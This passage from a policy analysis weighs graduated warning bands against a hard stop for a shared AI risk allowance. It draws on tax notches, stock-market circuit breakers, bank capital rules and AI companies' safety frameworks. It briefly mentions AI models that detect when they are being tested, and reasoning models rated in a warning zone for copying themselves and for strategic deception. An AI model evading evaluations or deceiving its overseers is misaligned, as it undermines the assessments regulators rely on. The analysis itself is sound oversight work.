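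A further difficulty is that warning bands depend on the remaining allowance, which doesn't reflect how capable models are. One reckless release in February could put the whole industry under the strictest band while its models were still fairly weak. Then, on 1 January, a new allowance would lift every restriction at once, when models were more capable than ever. The January problem looks worse to me, but a regulator can fix it by carrying some restrictions into the new year.

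### A three-band schedule for the worked example

The schedule below applies these restrictions to the invented allowance of 100 units. Its numbers are arbitrary, like the others in the example.

| Units left | Research | Scrutiny | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No band:** more than 60 | Developers log their use of compute | Evaluators in place, and a risk estimate before each release | No extra limits |
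| **First band:** 60 or fewer | 60-day waiting period, with 5% of compute for published safety research | At least twelve weeks of specified tests | Open to the public |
| **Second band:** 40 or fewer | 90-day waiting period, with at most 15% of compute for capabilities research | Proof of safeguards before the next capability threshold | Approved organisations first, then the public |
| **Third band:** 20 or fewer | Only models at least nine months old may do AI research, with at most 5% of compute for capabilities research and 25% for published safety research | Evaluators check every internal use of new models | Approved organisations only, with dangerous functions withheld |
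| **Stop:** none | No training of more capable models | Evaluators stay in place | No new releases |

The first band introduces the longer tests while the allowance still has room for everyone. The second begins when 40 units remain, because competition for places starts once fewer than 30 are left. The third begins just before the allowance falls to 18 units, the amount three careful releases need, and its limits on access reduce that need to 12. In every band, the regulator checks releases before they happen.

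The third band has no minimum share for customers, because a minimum would increase deployment when units are scarcest. Compute rules start before the last 20 units because they take months to reduce the number of releases, whereas a developer can withdraw a function in a day.

**Who decides.** Outside assessors estimate the risk from each release and from internal work. The total determines the band automatically, so no official chooses when to tighten the rules. Evaluators inside each company report whether it complies. The regulator rules on proof of safeguards and requests for exemptions, and publishes its reasons, except for trade secrets. A developer can appeal to a separate panel, but the restriction stays in force until the panel decides.

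**Moving back up.** Safe months restore no units, so the industry can return to a looser band within the year only if assessors find that they overcounted. Suppose 48 units remain and assessors estimate that a release uses 10. The total falls to 38, which starts the second band. Later evidence shows that the release used 6, so the total rises to 42. The regulator waits until the total reaches 45 before returning everyone to the first band, because otherwise small revisions could switch the rules on and off every few weeks.

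A single developer can get relief from a particular restriction sooner. If the developer shows in the third band that a withheld function is safe enough to open, the regulator may lift the restriction for that function only and deduct the extra units (2 in the earlier example).

A developer that breaks the rules moves down one band while the others stay where they are. If it is already in the third band, it has to halt new releases instead. It rejoins the others after six months of clean reports from its evaluators. When the new allowance begins in January, each developer keeps its December limits on research until its evaluators have assessed its newest model and the regulator has approved looser limits.

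## When bands weaken the rush and when they create new ones

The three-band schedule has four triggers instead of the hard stop's one, and developers could rush to beat each of them. Bands reduce the harm from rushing only if the smaller rushes together do less harm than the single large rush before a hard stop.

Tax economists, who have studied a similar choice, call a line a notch if a person's total tax jumps on crossing it, and a kink if only the tax on each further unit of income rises. A hard stop is a very large notch, because a developer may release a model the day before it but not the day after. A band edge is normally a smaller notch, but a regulator could turn some edges into kinks, for example with a waiting period that lengthens slightly with each unit of the allowance developers use.

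### Tax brackets in Pakistan

Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied the many notches in Pakistan's income tax in the late 2000s. Moving into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, not just the part above the line. For the self-employed, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so one extra rupee of income cost about 7,500 rupees in tax. People slightly above the line could have had more money after tax and more free time by earning less.

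Many taxpayers noticed the thresholds, and incomes clustered just below them and thinned out just above. Larger jumps in the tax rate produced larger clusters, so the cluster below 300,000 rupees was bigger than the one below 200,000, where the rate rose by only one point.

In 2008 the government offered wage earners an alternative schedule that applied a higher rate only to income above the line, and let them pay whichever tax was lower. This replaced the notches with kinks. An earlier draft, Kleven and Waseem (2012), *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, reports that the clusters at the old lines then vanished, except for a small one at 500,000 rupees, where wage earners still lost an exemption from filing a return. The new kinks produced no statistically significant clusters, even though each extra rupee above them was taxed at between 20% and 60%.

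That is encouraging for a regulator who wants to make a sharp threshold more gradual. But the new system was complicated, and about a fifth of the people who would have paid less under the alternative schedule didn't use it, so confusion may explain some of the muted response.

Confusion weakened the response to notches too. Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, includes later work on the same data. Among people in the income ranges where earning less would have left them better off, about 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed did not respond to the notches. The share who made this mistake fell slowly over time. AI companies have lawyers and would probably learn faster, but a regulator shouldn't take a first year without a rush as proof that an edge won't cause one.

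Release dates are also easier to move than incomes. Slemrod (2013) argues in *Buenas notches* that people respond to taxes most readily by changing when they do something. When the top American tax rate on capital gains was about to rise from 20% to 28% in 1987, investors sold far more than usual at the end of 1986. Before the top income tax rate rose in 1993, Wall Street increased the share of bonuses it paid at the end of the year from a third to two-thirds. Unlike paying a bonus a few weeks early, releasing a model a few weeks early may cause harm.

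### A model of hurry

The model below, like the 14-unit worked example, is invented for this comparison, and nobody has tested it on real developers. In it, each trigger is a date that everyone knows.

Developers plan one release a week on average, spread evenly over time. A developer can release *t* weeks early by skipping tests, but it then loses *t*² through faults and damage to its reputation. It loses 1 by releasing one week early, 36 by releasing six weeks early, and 40 by missing a hard stop.

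A developer whose release would fall *t* weeks after the stop will rush if *t*² is less than 40, or *t* is less than about 6.3. If the stop is replaced with five edges, eight weeks apart and with a penalty of 8 each, developers will rush only when they would miss an edge by less than √8, or about 2.8, weeks. About 14 releases are then rushed instead of six, but none skips as much testing as the most rushed releases under the single stop.

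The harm to everyone else depends on how it grows with the weeks skipped. If it also grows with the square, the total for the hard stop is

∫₀^√40 *t*² d*t* = 40^(3/2)/3 ≈ 84

and the total for the five edges is 5 × 8^(3/2)/3, or about 38. If the harm is simply proportional to the weeks skipped, both totals are 20, and the bands only spread the rush over more releases.

A smooth ramp takes this further. Suppose the loss from lateness starts at zero and grows by 1 each week, reaching 40 after forty weeks. Hurrying by *t* weeks then avoids a loss of *t* but adds one of *t*², so nearly everyone hurries, but only by the optimal half a week.

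| Rule | Longest rush | Releases hurried | Harm, if it grows with the square | Harm, if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stop costing 40 | 6.3 weeks | 6 | 84 | 20 |
| Five edges costing 8 each, eight weeks apart | 2.8 weeks | 14 | 38 | 20 |
| Five edges costing 8 each, one week apart | 4.5 weeks | 7 | 70 | 20 |
| Ramp rising to 40 over forty weeks | Half a week | 40 | 10 | 20 |

The last column is the same for every rule because of the assumption that skipping *t* weeks adds *t*² to a developer's loss. If a developer that already skips *t* weeks plans its release slightly later, its loss grows at a rate of 2*t* per week. Under every rule in the table, that loss climbs from 0 for releases planned before the first trigger to 40 for those planned well after the last. The weeks skipped must therefore add up to 20, half of that increase. Dividing the penalty differently changes only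 which developers skip them.

The case for bands depends on whether skipping six weeks of tests is more than six times as bad as skipping one. It often will be, because testers tend to find the most common faults early. The last week of a twelve-week programme therefore adds least, and a developer that cuts further loses weeks that would have found more. But some tests give no result until they finish. If the most important one ends in week twelve, skipping only that week loses its result, as skipping six would. Harm would then depend on the number of hurried releases, and the five edges would more than double it.

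In the worked example, skipping eight weeks of tests adds 4 units of risk to a release. If the added risk grows with the square of the testing time skipped, the five band edges reduce the risk added by rushing from about 5.3 units to 2.4, saving roughly half the risk of a careful release. If it grows in proportion to the time skipped, rushing wastes 10 units under either rule. Bands may have better justifications, such as slowing research while there is still time to use the delay.

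Real bands usually end in a stop, and they reduce the rush before it only if they also reduce the loss for missing it. This condition is easy to miss in the example with five edges. Suppose three edges, each with a loss of 8, come before a stop. If they reduce the loss for missing the stop from 40 to 16, total harm on the squared measure is 44. If that loss stays at 40, total harm is 107, which is worse than the 84 with no bands.

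If a band limits only research, the last release before the stop stays as valuable as ever, and developers will rush for it. The third band in the schedule confines new models to approved organisations and withholds some of their functions, which makes that last release less valuable and should weaken the rush. A band made up only of compute caps might not have this effect.

### Edges too close together

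With five edges one week apart, a developer can skip 4.5 weeks of tests and get ahead of all five at once. This brings the harm on the squared measure back up to 70, compared with 84 for a single stop. To prevent this in the model, the edges need to be at least 2.8 weeks apart, which is the longest rush that one edge alone can cause. Kleven and Waseem faced the same problem in Pakistan, where the three lowest tax thresholds for the self-employed were 100,000, 110,000 and 125,000 rupees. They left those thresholds out of their main estimates partly because taxpayers might have jumped more than one at a time.

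One example comes from China's stock exchanges in January 2016. After a turbulent year, the regulator introduced circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far. According to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, a 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

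On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in seven minutes. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening, including the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. According to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016), it was the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets.

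Analysts and investors quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the triggers were too low and too close together. A spokesman for the regulator said the rule was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. Both views can be right. Prices might have fallen on those days anyway, but once the first halt ended, anyone who wanted to sell knew that another small fall would lock them in until the next day.

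*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows how a rule that closes the market can pull the price towards the trigger, even in a market with no other imperfections. In its model, an optimistic investor borrows to hold more shares than a pessimistic one. If the market closes, the optimist can't sell to limit its losses, so it sells some shares as soon as a closure looks likely. That leaves the pessimist to set the price. The price falls and swings more, which makes a closure even more likely. Economists call this pull the magnet effect. It is negligible while the price is far from the trigger and grows as the price approaches.

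The final version (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) adds data that support the model's predictions, including a surge in trading near the trigger. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related pattern in a small group of Chinese shares that were rising towards their own daily price ceilings. On one measure, the pull towards those ceilings was six times as strong once the whole market came within 3% of a halt. However, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy describes the results of theoretical models as mixed and notes cases in which limits on price movements can benefit society.

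American experience gives some support to wider spacing. In October 1997 a fall of 350 points in the Dow Jones index, about 4.5%, halted trading for half an hour. The index reached the next trigger, a fall of 550 points or about 7%, 24 minutes after trading resumed. Regulators have since moved the triggers further apart, to 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020 the 7% trigger halted trading on four days, but the market didn't reach the 13% trigger on any of them. Two American episodes and one Chinese one are too few, though, to separate the effect of spacing from other differences, such as the large role of individual investors in China.

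Investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt can sell in seconds, whereas developers who fear being unable to release after a trigger need weeks to prepare a release. Yet hurried releases, like hurried sales, bring the trigger closer. Suppose 61 units of the allowance remain and the next band edges are at 60 and 40. Three careful releases would leave 43 units, inside the first band. Three hurried ones would leave 31, taking the industry through the first band and into the second.

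Chen, Petukhov and Wang warn that records from before circuit breakers existed can make regulators badly underestimate how often the market will reach one, and so set the threshold too tight. A regulator who used today's release dates to predict how fast developers would use an allowance could make the same mistake. Developers would reach the edge of each band sooner than planned, because they would be rushing to release before it.

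### Banks that kept their distance

A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before its creditors have to. Under Basel III, the international rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, banks must always keep a minimum amount of capital. They also hold buffers above that minimum, which they may use in bad times. A bank that uses its buffers faces limits on dividends and bonuses that tighten as it uses more. This arrangement is close to a warning band, and the covid-19 pandemic was its first serious test.

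Supervisors told banks they expected buffers to be used if necessary. *Caution*, a European Central Bank working paper by Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues (2022), found that euro-area banks close to the trigger for these limits cut lending instead. They lent companies about 3.5% less than other banks did. To check that this didn't just reflect weaker demand for loans, Couaillier and colleagues compared what different banks lent to the same company. They also compared banks that were otherwise similar but were at different distances from the trigger.

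The banks' caution also affected their customers. Relative to other companies, those that had relied mainly on banks near the trigger borrowed about 2.5% less and cut their staff by nearly 1%. Government loan guarantees offset part of the damage. In the journal version, Couaillier and colleagues (2025) add that banks cut lending more when their customers had more unused credit to draw on.

Limits on dividends are only one possible reason why a gradual penalty would keep banks away from the buffers altogether. Investors might read any use of the buffers as a sign of trouble and charge more for funding. Supervisors might scrutinise the bank more closely, and the bank couldn't know how long they would give it to rebuild its capital. These consequences may arrive all at once when a bank crosses the line, so the rule may have worked as a notch for banks even though it resembled a kink on paper.

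The banks also responded to a nearby trigger by taking on less risk, not by rushing. Their caution was a problem only because the economy needed loans, and the same caution would be welcome from AI developers. Developers who share an allowance would probably respond differently, because they have less control over how close they are to the limit. A bank reaches its trigger through its own losses and lending, so it can stay clear by lending less. A developer can hold back completely and still see rivals use up the shared allowance. The halibut crews hurried when they shared one catch limit, and the Canadian crews slowed down once each boat had its own.

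Individual bands might therefore encourage caution instead of the haste that shared bands produce. If each of the three developers had a third of the allowance, with its own band edges within that share, a rival's release couldn't move it closer to the next edge. A hurried release would use 10 units of the developer's own share instead of 6, and so bring stricter rules sooner. The developer would have much less reason to rush to release before a particular date, although it would still want to reach customers before its rivals.

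The bank evidence also suggests that a developer might press its assessors for lower risk estimates to stay out of a stricter band, partly because of what investors would think. Publishing each developer's band would strengthen that incentive, but keeping the bands secret would make them harder for outsiders to check.

### The three developers again

In the worked example, a rule requiring twelve weeks of tests prevents the hurried release, but developers can still rush before the rule takes effect or at an earlier stage of their work.

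Suppose the rule starts when 60 units remain, 61 are left, and all three developers have tested for four weeks. Each can release now or wait eight more weeks. If all three release now, they use 30 units instead of the 18 they would use by waiting. The extra 12 units would have covered two additional careful releases later in the year.

Still, the incentive to hurry is weaker than at the end of the allowance. With 60 units left, there is room for every developer's release, so a developer that waits loses eight weeks of sales but can still release. If a model sells steadily for a year, eight weeks are worth about 15% of its value. With 14 units left and a check before each release, hurrying raised a developer's chance of releasing by at least a third. A developer that expected faults in a hurried model to cost it a quarter of the model's value would hurry at the later trigger but not at the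 earlier one. It might hurry at both if customers tend to stay with whichever company releases first.

Suppose the twelve-week rule is in force and 14 units remain. If all three developers finish training on the same day, each again has a two-in-three chance of a place. A developer that finishes a week earlier can start its tests a week earlier, apply first and be certain of a place. That gain of one-third in probability equals the smallest gain from hurrying before the rule existed.

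The pressure to hurry now falls on training instead of testing. A developer might stop training early, or start the twelve weeks with an unfinished version and improve it during that time. The regulator could restart the clock after any significant change, but developers would then argue about what counts as significant. It is unclear whether rushing training is safer than cutting tests, because a shorter training run may produce a weaker model but may also leave out the work that makes it reliable.

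A testing rule doesn't make room for enough releases to end this contest, but withholding dangerous functions does, because all three restricted releases fit into the 14 units. Developers might then compete for the 2 units left over, but the right to open withheld functions to the public is worth much less than the right to release at all.

### Shaping the edges

The simplest improvement to the three-band schedule is to require twelve weeks of tests from the first day of the year. Developers would then have no starting edge to release before. The change would also solve a spacing problem. The edges are 20 units apart, so three careful releases, which use 18 units, can cross only one edge, while three hurried ones, which use 30, can cross two. With more developers or riskier models, the gaps would have to be wider.

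The regulator should also approve releases one at a time and apply whichever band is in force when each application reaches the front of the queue. If three developers applied together with 61 units left and no testing rule yet in place, the first hurried release would leave 51 units, and the other two developers would have to finish their twelve weeks of testing. This prevents a group from crossing a band's threshold together under the old rule, but it makes first place in the queue more valuable. The regulator would therefore do better to draw lots among developers that apply in the same month than to reward the fastest.

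Some restrictions suit a ramp. The schedule imposes a 60-day waiting period at 60 units left and a 90-day one at 40. A rule of one and a half days for every unit used gives the same waits at those two points, with no sudden jump between them:

| Units left | Wait under the schedule | Wait under the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | None | 30 days |
| 61 | None | 58.5 days |
| 60 | 60 days | 60 days |
| 41 | 60 days | 88.5 days |
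| 40 | 90 days | 90 days |

Under the schedule, developers lose 60 days when the total falls from 61 to 60, so they have good reason to rush before that happens or dispute the estimate. Under the ramp, they lose a day and a half at that point, so they have less to gain from bargaining over any single unit. This partly answers the fear that developers will gradually weaken the bands by arguing over where the edges lie.

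American lawmakers made a similar change in 2010 when they extended a tax credit for people buying their first home. The original $8,000 credit had an income cutoff of $75,000 for a single person, which they replaced with a gradual reduction. Slemrod concludes that notches are worse than smoother schedules unless they make a rule cheaper to run or easier to notice. Both exceptions matter here. A journalist can remember that the wait is 60 days in the first band, but under a smooth schedule would need the latest count to work out that today's wait is 73.5 days. Some restrictions also have no intermediate setting, because a dangerous function is either available to the public or not.

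Where a jump is unavoidable, the regulator can reduce the reward for releasing a model just before it. If a developer released a model after four weeks of tests, before a stricter rule began, the regulator could require it to complete the other eight weeks while the model stayed in service. This is easier to enforce than withdrawing a model that people depend on, although it leaves the public exposed for those eight weeks. If the later tests found a serious fault, the developer would have to restrict the model, and the assessors would deduct the extra units from the allowance.

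The rule also has to define "release". If the release date alone decides which band applies, a developer could sell a new model to five customers the day before a stricter band begins and to five million the week after under the old terms, much as Wall Street firms moved bonuses from January to December. The old terms should therefore cover only the users a model already has when the band changes, and any large expansion should need approval under the current band.

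## Where to place the bands when risk estimates are uncertain and slow

The three-band schedule has edges at 60, 40 and 20 units. A real regulator would have only an estimate of how many units remain, although most of the examples so far have assumed that the number is known. Developers would also keep using units for a while after a warning, because restrictions take time to lower risk. A warning line therefore has to be far enough above zero to allow for both the error in the estimate and the delay.

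### The smallest safe distance

Suppose developers use *v* units a week and the lead time is *L* weeks. They will use *v* × *L* units before the response to a warning lowers the risk. Suppose also that the estimate of the remaining allowance has a standard error of σ units, which measures how far it typically lies from the truth. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true figure is more than 1.645 standard errors below the estimate only 5% of the time. A regulator that wants to be 95% sure of having some allowance left when the response takes effect should place the line at least *d* units above zero, where

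*d* = *v* × *L* + 1.645 × σ

If developers use 1 unit a week, the lead time is eight weeks, and the standard error is 5 units, then *d* is 8 + 1.645 × 5, or about 16 units. About half of this distance covers the delay and half covers the uncertainty.

The rate in the formula should be the rate at which developers use units after the warning. It may be much higher than the rate before the warning, because developers would know that a stricter rule is close and could rush to use units first. The table shows what would happen in such a rush with the line at 16.2 units.

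| Units used per week after the warning | Used in eight weeks | Chance of overshoot | Line needed to keep the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5% | 16.2 units |
| 1.5 | 12 | 20% | 20.2 units |
| 2 | 16 | 48% | 24.2 units |
| 3 | 24 | 94% | 32.2 units |

If weekly use of the allowance doubles as soon as the warning comes, the chance of staying within the allowance with this line is only slightly better than even. If it doubles halfway through the eight weeks, use averages 1.5 units a week and the chance of overshoot is 20%.

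Even the larger distances are minimums, because they only ensure that some of the allowance is left when the response takes effect. If the response halves use to half a unit a week and 20 weeks of the year remain, developers will use another 10 units, so the line should be 10 units higher.

The formula also shows that the three-band schedule may cap research computing power too late. Developers who used the whole allowance evenly over a year would use about 1.9 units a week. A developer can withhold a dangerous function in a day, so that restriction can wait until about 8.5 units are left. A cap on research computing power might take six months to reduce the number of releases, so it would need to start with about 58 units left. The schedule starts the cap at 40 units, which is early enough only if the cap works within about four months. Starting it in the first band would be safer.

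A single release can also use many units at once. If 17 units remain and the regulator approves a hurried release that uses 10, the total falls to 7, well below a warning line at 16, before the industry gets any warning. The regulator could apply the stricter band to any release that would take the total below the line.

A hard stop needs a margin for error too. If the regulator stops everything when its estimate reaches zero, there is a 50% chance that the true allowance has already run out. To be 95% sure that it hasn't, the regulator would have to stop when it estimates that about 8 units are left, even if the stop worked instantly.

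### How wrong the count could be

A standard error of 5 units is probably too optimistic. When 16 units remain, the assessors have counted 84, so an error of 5 is only 6% of that count. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods for modelling AI risk. Engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail, but nobody can do the same for a general-purpose AI system. Google DeepMind, in a safety report on its model Gemini 3 Pro, calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "highly uncertain" because it has so little past data.

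Errors may also accumulate instead of cancelling out. Suppose the assessors have counted nine releases, each with a standard error of 2 units. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is √9 × 2, or 6 units. If the assessors make the same mistake every time, it is 9 × 2, or 18 units, and the warning line has to move up to about 38. Assessors who rely on the same tests could easily repeat a mistake, for example if models can detect when someone is testing them.

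The true risk might even be twice the count. In that case, when the assessors have counted 42 units, developers have really used 84. Over the next eight weeks they appear to use 8 more but really use 16, which exhausts the allowance. The line would have to be at 58 units remaining, so the regulator would impose its last restrictions with more than half of the allowance apparently unused. Developers would object strongly, and the regulator could not prove them wrong.

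### The cost of a false alarm

Moving the line up produces more false alarms, meaning warnings when the allowance would have lasted anyway. The harm from a false alarm depends on the restrictions it triggers. Suppose assessors estimate that 16 units are left when the true figure is 30. Under the third band's limits on access, developers lose some sales. If the regulator instead has only a hard stop, placed at 16 units for safety, nobody may release anything until the assessors find their mistake or a new allowance begins in January.

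A simple calculation shows how this should affect the margin. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of failing to act before an overshoot, and assume that acting would prevent the overshoot. If the chance of overshoot is *p*, the regulator should act when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Suppose a missed overshoot does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm that triggers a mild band, and a false alarm that triggers a hard stop does 20 times as much. The regulator should then start the band once the chance of overshoot reaches about 1%, but should stop the industry only at about 17%. If the risk estimate has a standard error of 5 units, the band should start about 12 units below the limit and the stop about 5 units below it. These ratios are invented, and a mild band may only reduce an overshoot instead of preventing it. The calculation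 still supports using mild restrictions early, because a regulator that can only impose a hard stop has good reason to wait.

Repeating the estimate makes at least one false alarm more likely. If 20 units really remain and the line is at 16.2, each new estimate has about a 22% chance of falling below the line and causing a false alarm. With six independent monthly estimates, the chance of at least one false alarm is 78%.

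If a second estimate would take four weeks, the regulator should act on the first and check it afterwards. Averaging two independent estimates would cut the standard error from 5 units to 3.5 and reduce the margin needed by 2.4 units, but developers would use 4 units of the allowance during the wait.

### Why leaving a band should take longer

The same calculation favours waiting before lifting a restriction. A four-week check before imposing a restriction adds 4 units of risk, whereas a four-week check before lifting one delays developers but leaves the restriction in force. The regulator can also undo an unnecessary restriction within weeks, but if it lifts a necessary one, a developer may release a model that nobody can fully withdraw.

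The schedule lets the industry leave the second band when the estimated total remaining rises to 45 units, five above the threshold for entering it. With a standard error of 5 units, the regulator can be only 84% sure at that point that more than 40 units remain. To be 95% sure, it would need an estimate of about 48. The rule for leaving could require two assessments above 48 at least four weeks apart, one of them by people who did not make the original estimate. These requirements matter because developers have an incentive to look only for errors that overstated the risk used.

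A very demanding exit rule prolongs false alarms. If leaving a band takes six months, every false alarm lasts at least that long, and developers will fight each warning as hard as they would fight a stop. Bands with mild restrictions that lower risk only slightly should therefore be easier to leave than bands with strict ones.

### Warning lines at AI companies

AI developers have used warning lines since 2023, although theirs measure a model's ability, not the remaining allowance. Anthropic's first safety policy included a buffer measured in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upward for more efficient methods. With the buffer, a test would trigger a warning before a model had the dangerous ability, early enough to allow for progress before the next test. Anthropic replaced the buffer with more general requirements in October 2024.

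Google DeepMind took a similar approach in its first framework, from May 2024. It aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). It intended the tests to leave a safety buffer large enough to cover the gap between rounds of testing.

A buffer of this kind gives less time when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold increase takes about nine months. If growth reaches a hundredfold a year, the same increase takes less than five. Safeguards that need six months to build would be ready in time only in the first case.

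Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now uses "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. Google can base a threshold on test results, expert judgement or other information. It may test more often or adjust the threshold if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans will add safeguards. But if Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may instead change the threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company whose model triggered the alert decide that the threshold was too low.

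Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2026. According to Google's model card, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3 Pro had already reached that threshold, and the newer model was more capable in this area but still below the critical level. Google said it was continuing to add safeguards. Once one model has reached the alert threshold, the next can get much closer to the critical level without crossing another line, so a regulator would want more than one line between the alert threshold and the critical level.

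Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework adds lower "tracked" levels for some risks, with lighter requirements than the critical levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on this version, welcomes the addition but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Stelling and colleagues, who reviewed an earlier version, recommended that the company also monitor signs of risk other than capability.

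In China, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" as an early warning before the "red line" of unacceptable danger. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need stricter proof of safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI built a framework around these lines in July 2025. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides models into three zones:

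- **Green:** developers may deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** developers should strengthen safeguards and control deployment.
- **Red:** developers should suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk.

The laboratory tested 18 models from several developers and found none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and several reasoning models were in the yellow zone for copying themselves or for strategic deception. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

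Thirteen of the 18 were open models that anyone could already download, so at least five of the models in the yellow zone for persuasion must have been open. The developers of those open models could no longer control deployment, even if they wanted to follow the framework.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), of Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, argue that open models should cross a warning line at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model. In the yellow zone, a developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by offering the model through a service it controls while it decides whether to publish the weights. Z.AI followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access first, then widening access, and publishing the weights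 only after it had completed its safety evaluations.

In the formula, publishing a model's weights makes the lead time indefinite, at least for restrictions on the model itself. No warning line is far enough from zero to allow for that, so the regulator has to decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. Tse and colleagues also warn that small risks from successive releases can add up even when each looks acceptable. They recommend periodic reviews of whether thresholds should change, but they do not set a limit on total risk.

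These warning lines differ in how much happens without a further decision.

| Warning line | What reaching it requires | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Stricter safeguards, or a pause if they are not ready | Whether the tests show that a model has reached the line |
| Google, 2026 | An assessment and a response plan | Whether to add safeguards or change the threshold |
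| Shanghai AI Lab, 2025 | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Which safeguards, and how much control |
| Tse and colleagues, 2026 | A restricted or staged release | How to restrict or stage it |

Anthropic's original policy was the most automatic on paper, but the company later withdrew the most demanding part, the pause. The Chinese frameworks are recommendations to developers. Even crossing a red line only "can trigger" restrictions, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), so the consequences are uncertain. At Google, the only automatic response to an alert is more analysis.

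### American banks and the 90-day limit

Since 1991, American law has sorted banks into five bands according to their capital, ending in a hard stop. Congress introduced this system after the savings and loan crisis, when critics accused supervisors of acting too slowly and too gently. The law aims to protect the fund that insures bank deposits. The table gives the main ratios as they stood in 2011. A bank also moves down a band if it falls short on certain other ratios.

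| Category | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of assets, weighted by risk | No extra limits |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | Limits on deposits that the bank obtains through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Stricter measures, which can include dismissing directors and managers |
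| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Closure, generally within 90 days |

The bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, can make an exception to the 90-day rule if they agree that another course would better limit the fund's long-term losses. They have to document their reasons.

The financial crisis was the first severe test of these rules. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, covers the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 223 were still in trouble. Another 46 had merged or wound themselves up at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had returned to health.

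All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was about 28% of the bank's assets, compared with 29% for 25 banks that failed without entering the bottom three categories. After adjusting for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated that passing through those categories reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance. More than 300 bank failures from 2007 onward cost the fund nearly $60 billion.

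This comparison probably makes the ladder look less useful than it was. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the triggers, as European banks did to avoid limits on dividends. Some may have avoided failure that way, but they are not among the 569. But once a bank had fallen into the lower categories, the restrictions rarely restored it to health within the period.

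GAO's main explanation is that reported capital lags behind a bank's problems. When borrowers stop paying, a bank's loans lose value, but its reported capital may not fall until the bank records the losses. In 2006, well before most of the failures in 2009 and 2010, the share of bad loans at banks that later failed was already rising above the share at healthy banks. In GAO's statistical model, a typical increase in bad loans (one standard deviation) raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%.

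Capital often fell late, and then too fast for the ladder to work. Nearly half of the banks that failed had spent two quarters or less in the bottom three categories. Of the 270 that went through the ladder, 40% entered below its first corrective step, as significantly or critically undercapitalised, so they skipped the stage at which a plan to restore capital might have helped most.

Supervisors' watch lists, based partly on earnings, bad loans and how easily a bank could raise cash, gave better warnings than capital levels did. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, more than four-fifths had been on such a list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But supervisors did not have to act when a bank was listed. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action outside the ladder until their last 180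 days.

So the warning that triggered an automatic response came late, and supervisors had no automatic response to the earlier one. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) had anticipated this and recommended "tripwires" that would force supervisors to act on specific unsafe practices. Congress based the new ladder mainly on capital. It also told supervisors to set standards for management, pay and loan quality, but supervisors made little use of their power to enforce those standards.

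The regulators' main defence was that nobody had designed the ladder for such a sudden downturn. The Federal Reserve's inspector general partly supported them, concluding that supervisors had applied the rules appropriately but that the downturn and the reliance on capital had limited the results (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). This explanation is fair, but a warning system is most useful when conditions deteriorate quickly.

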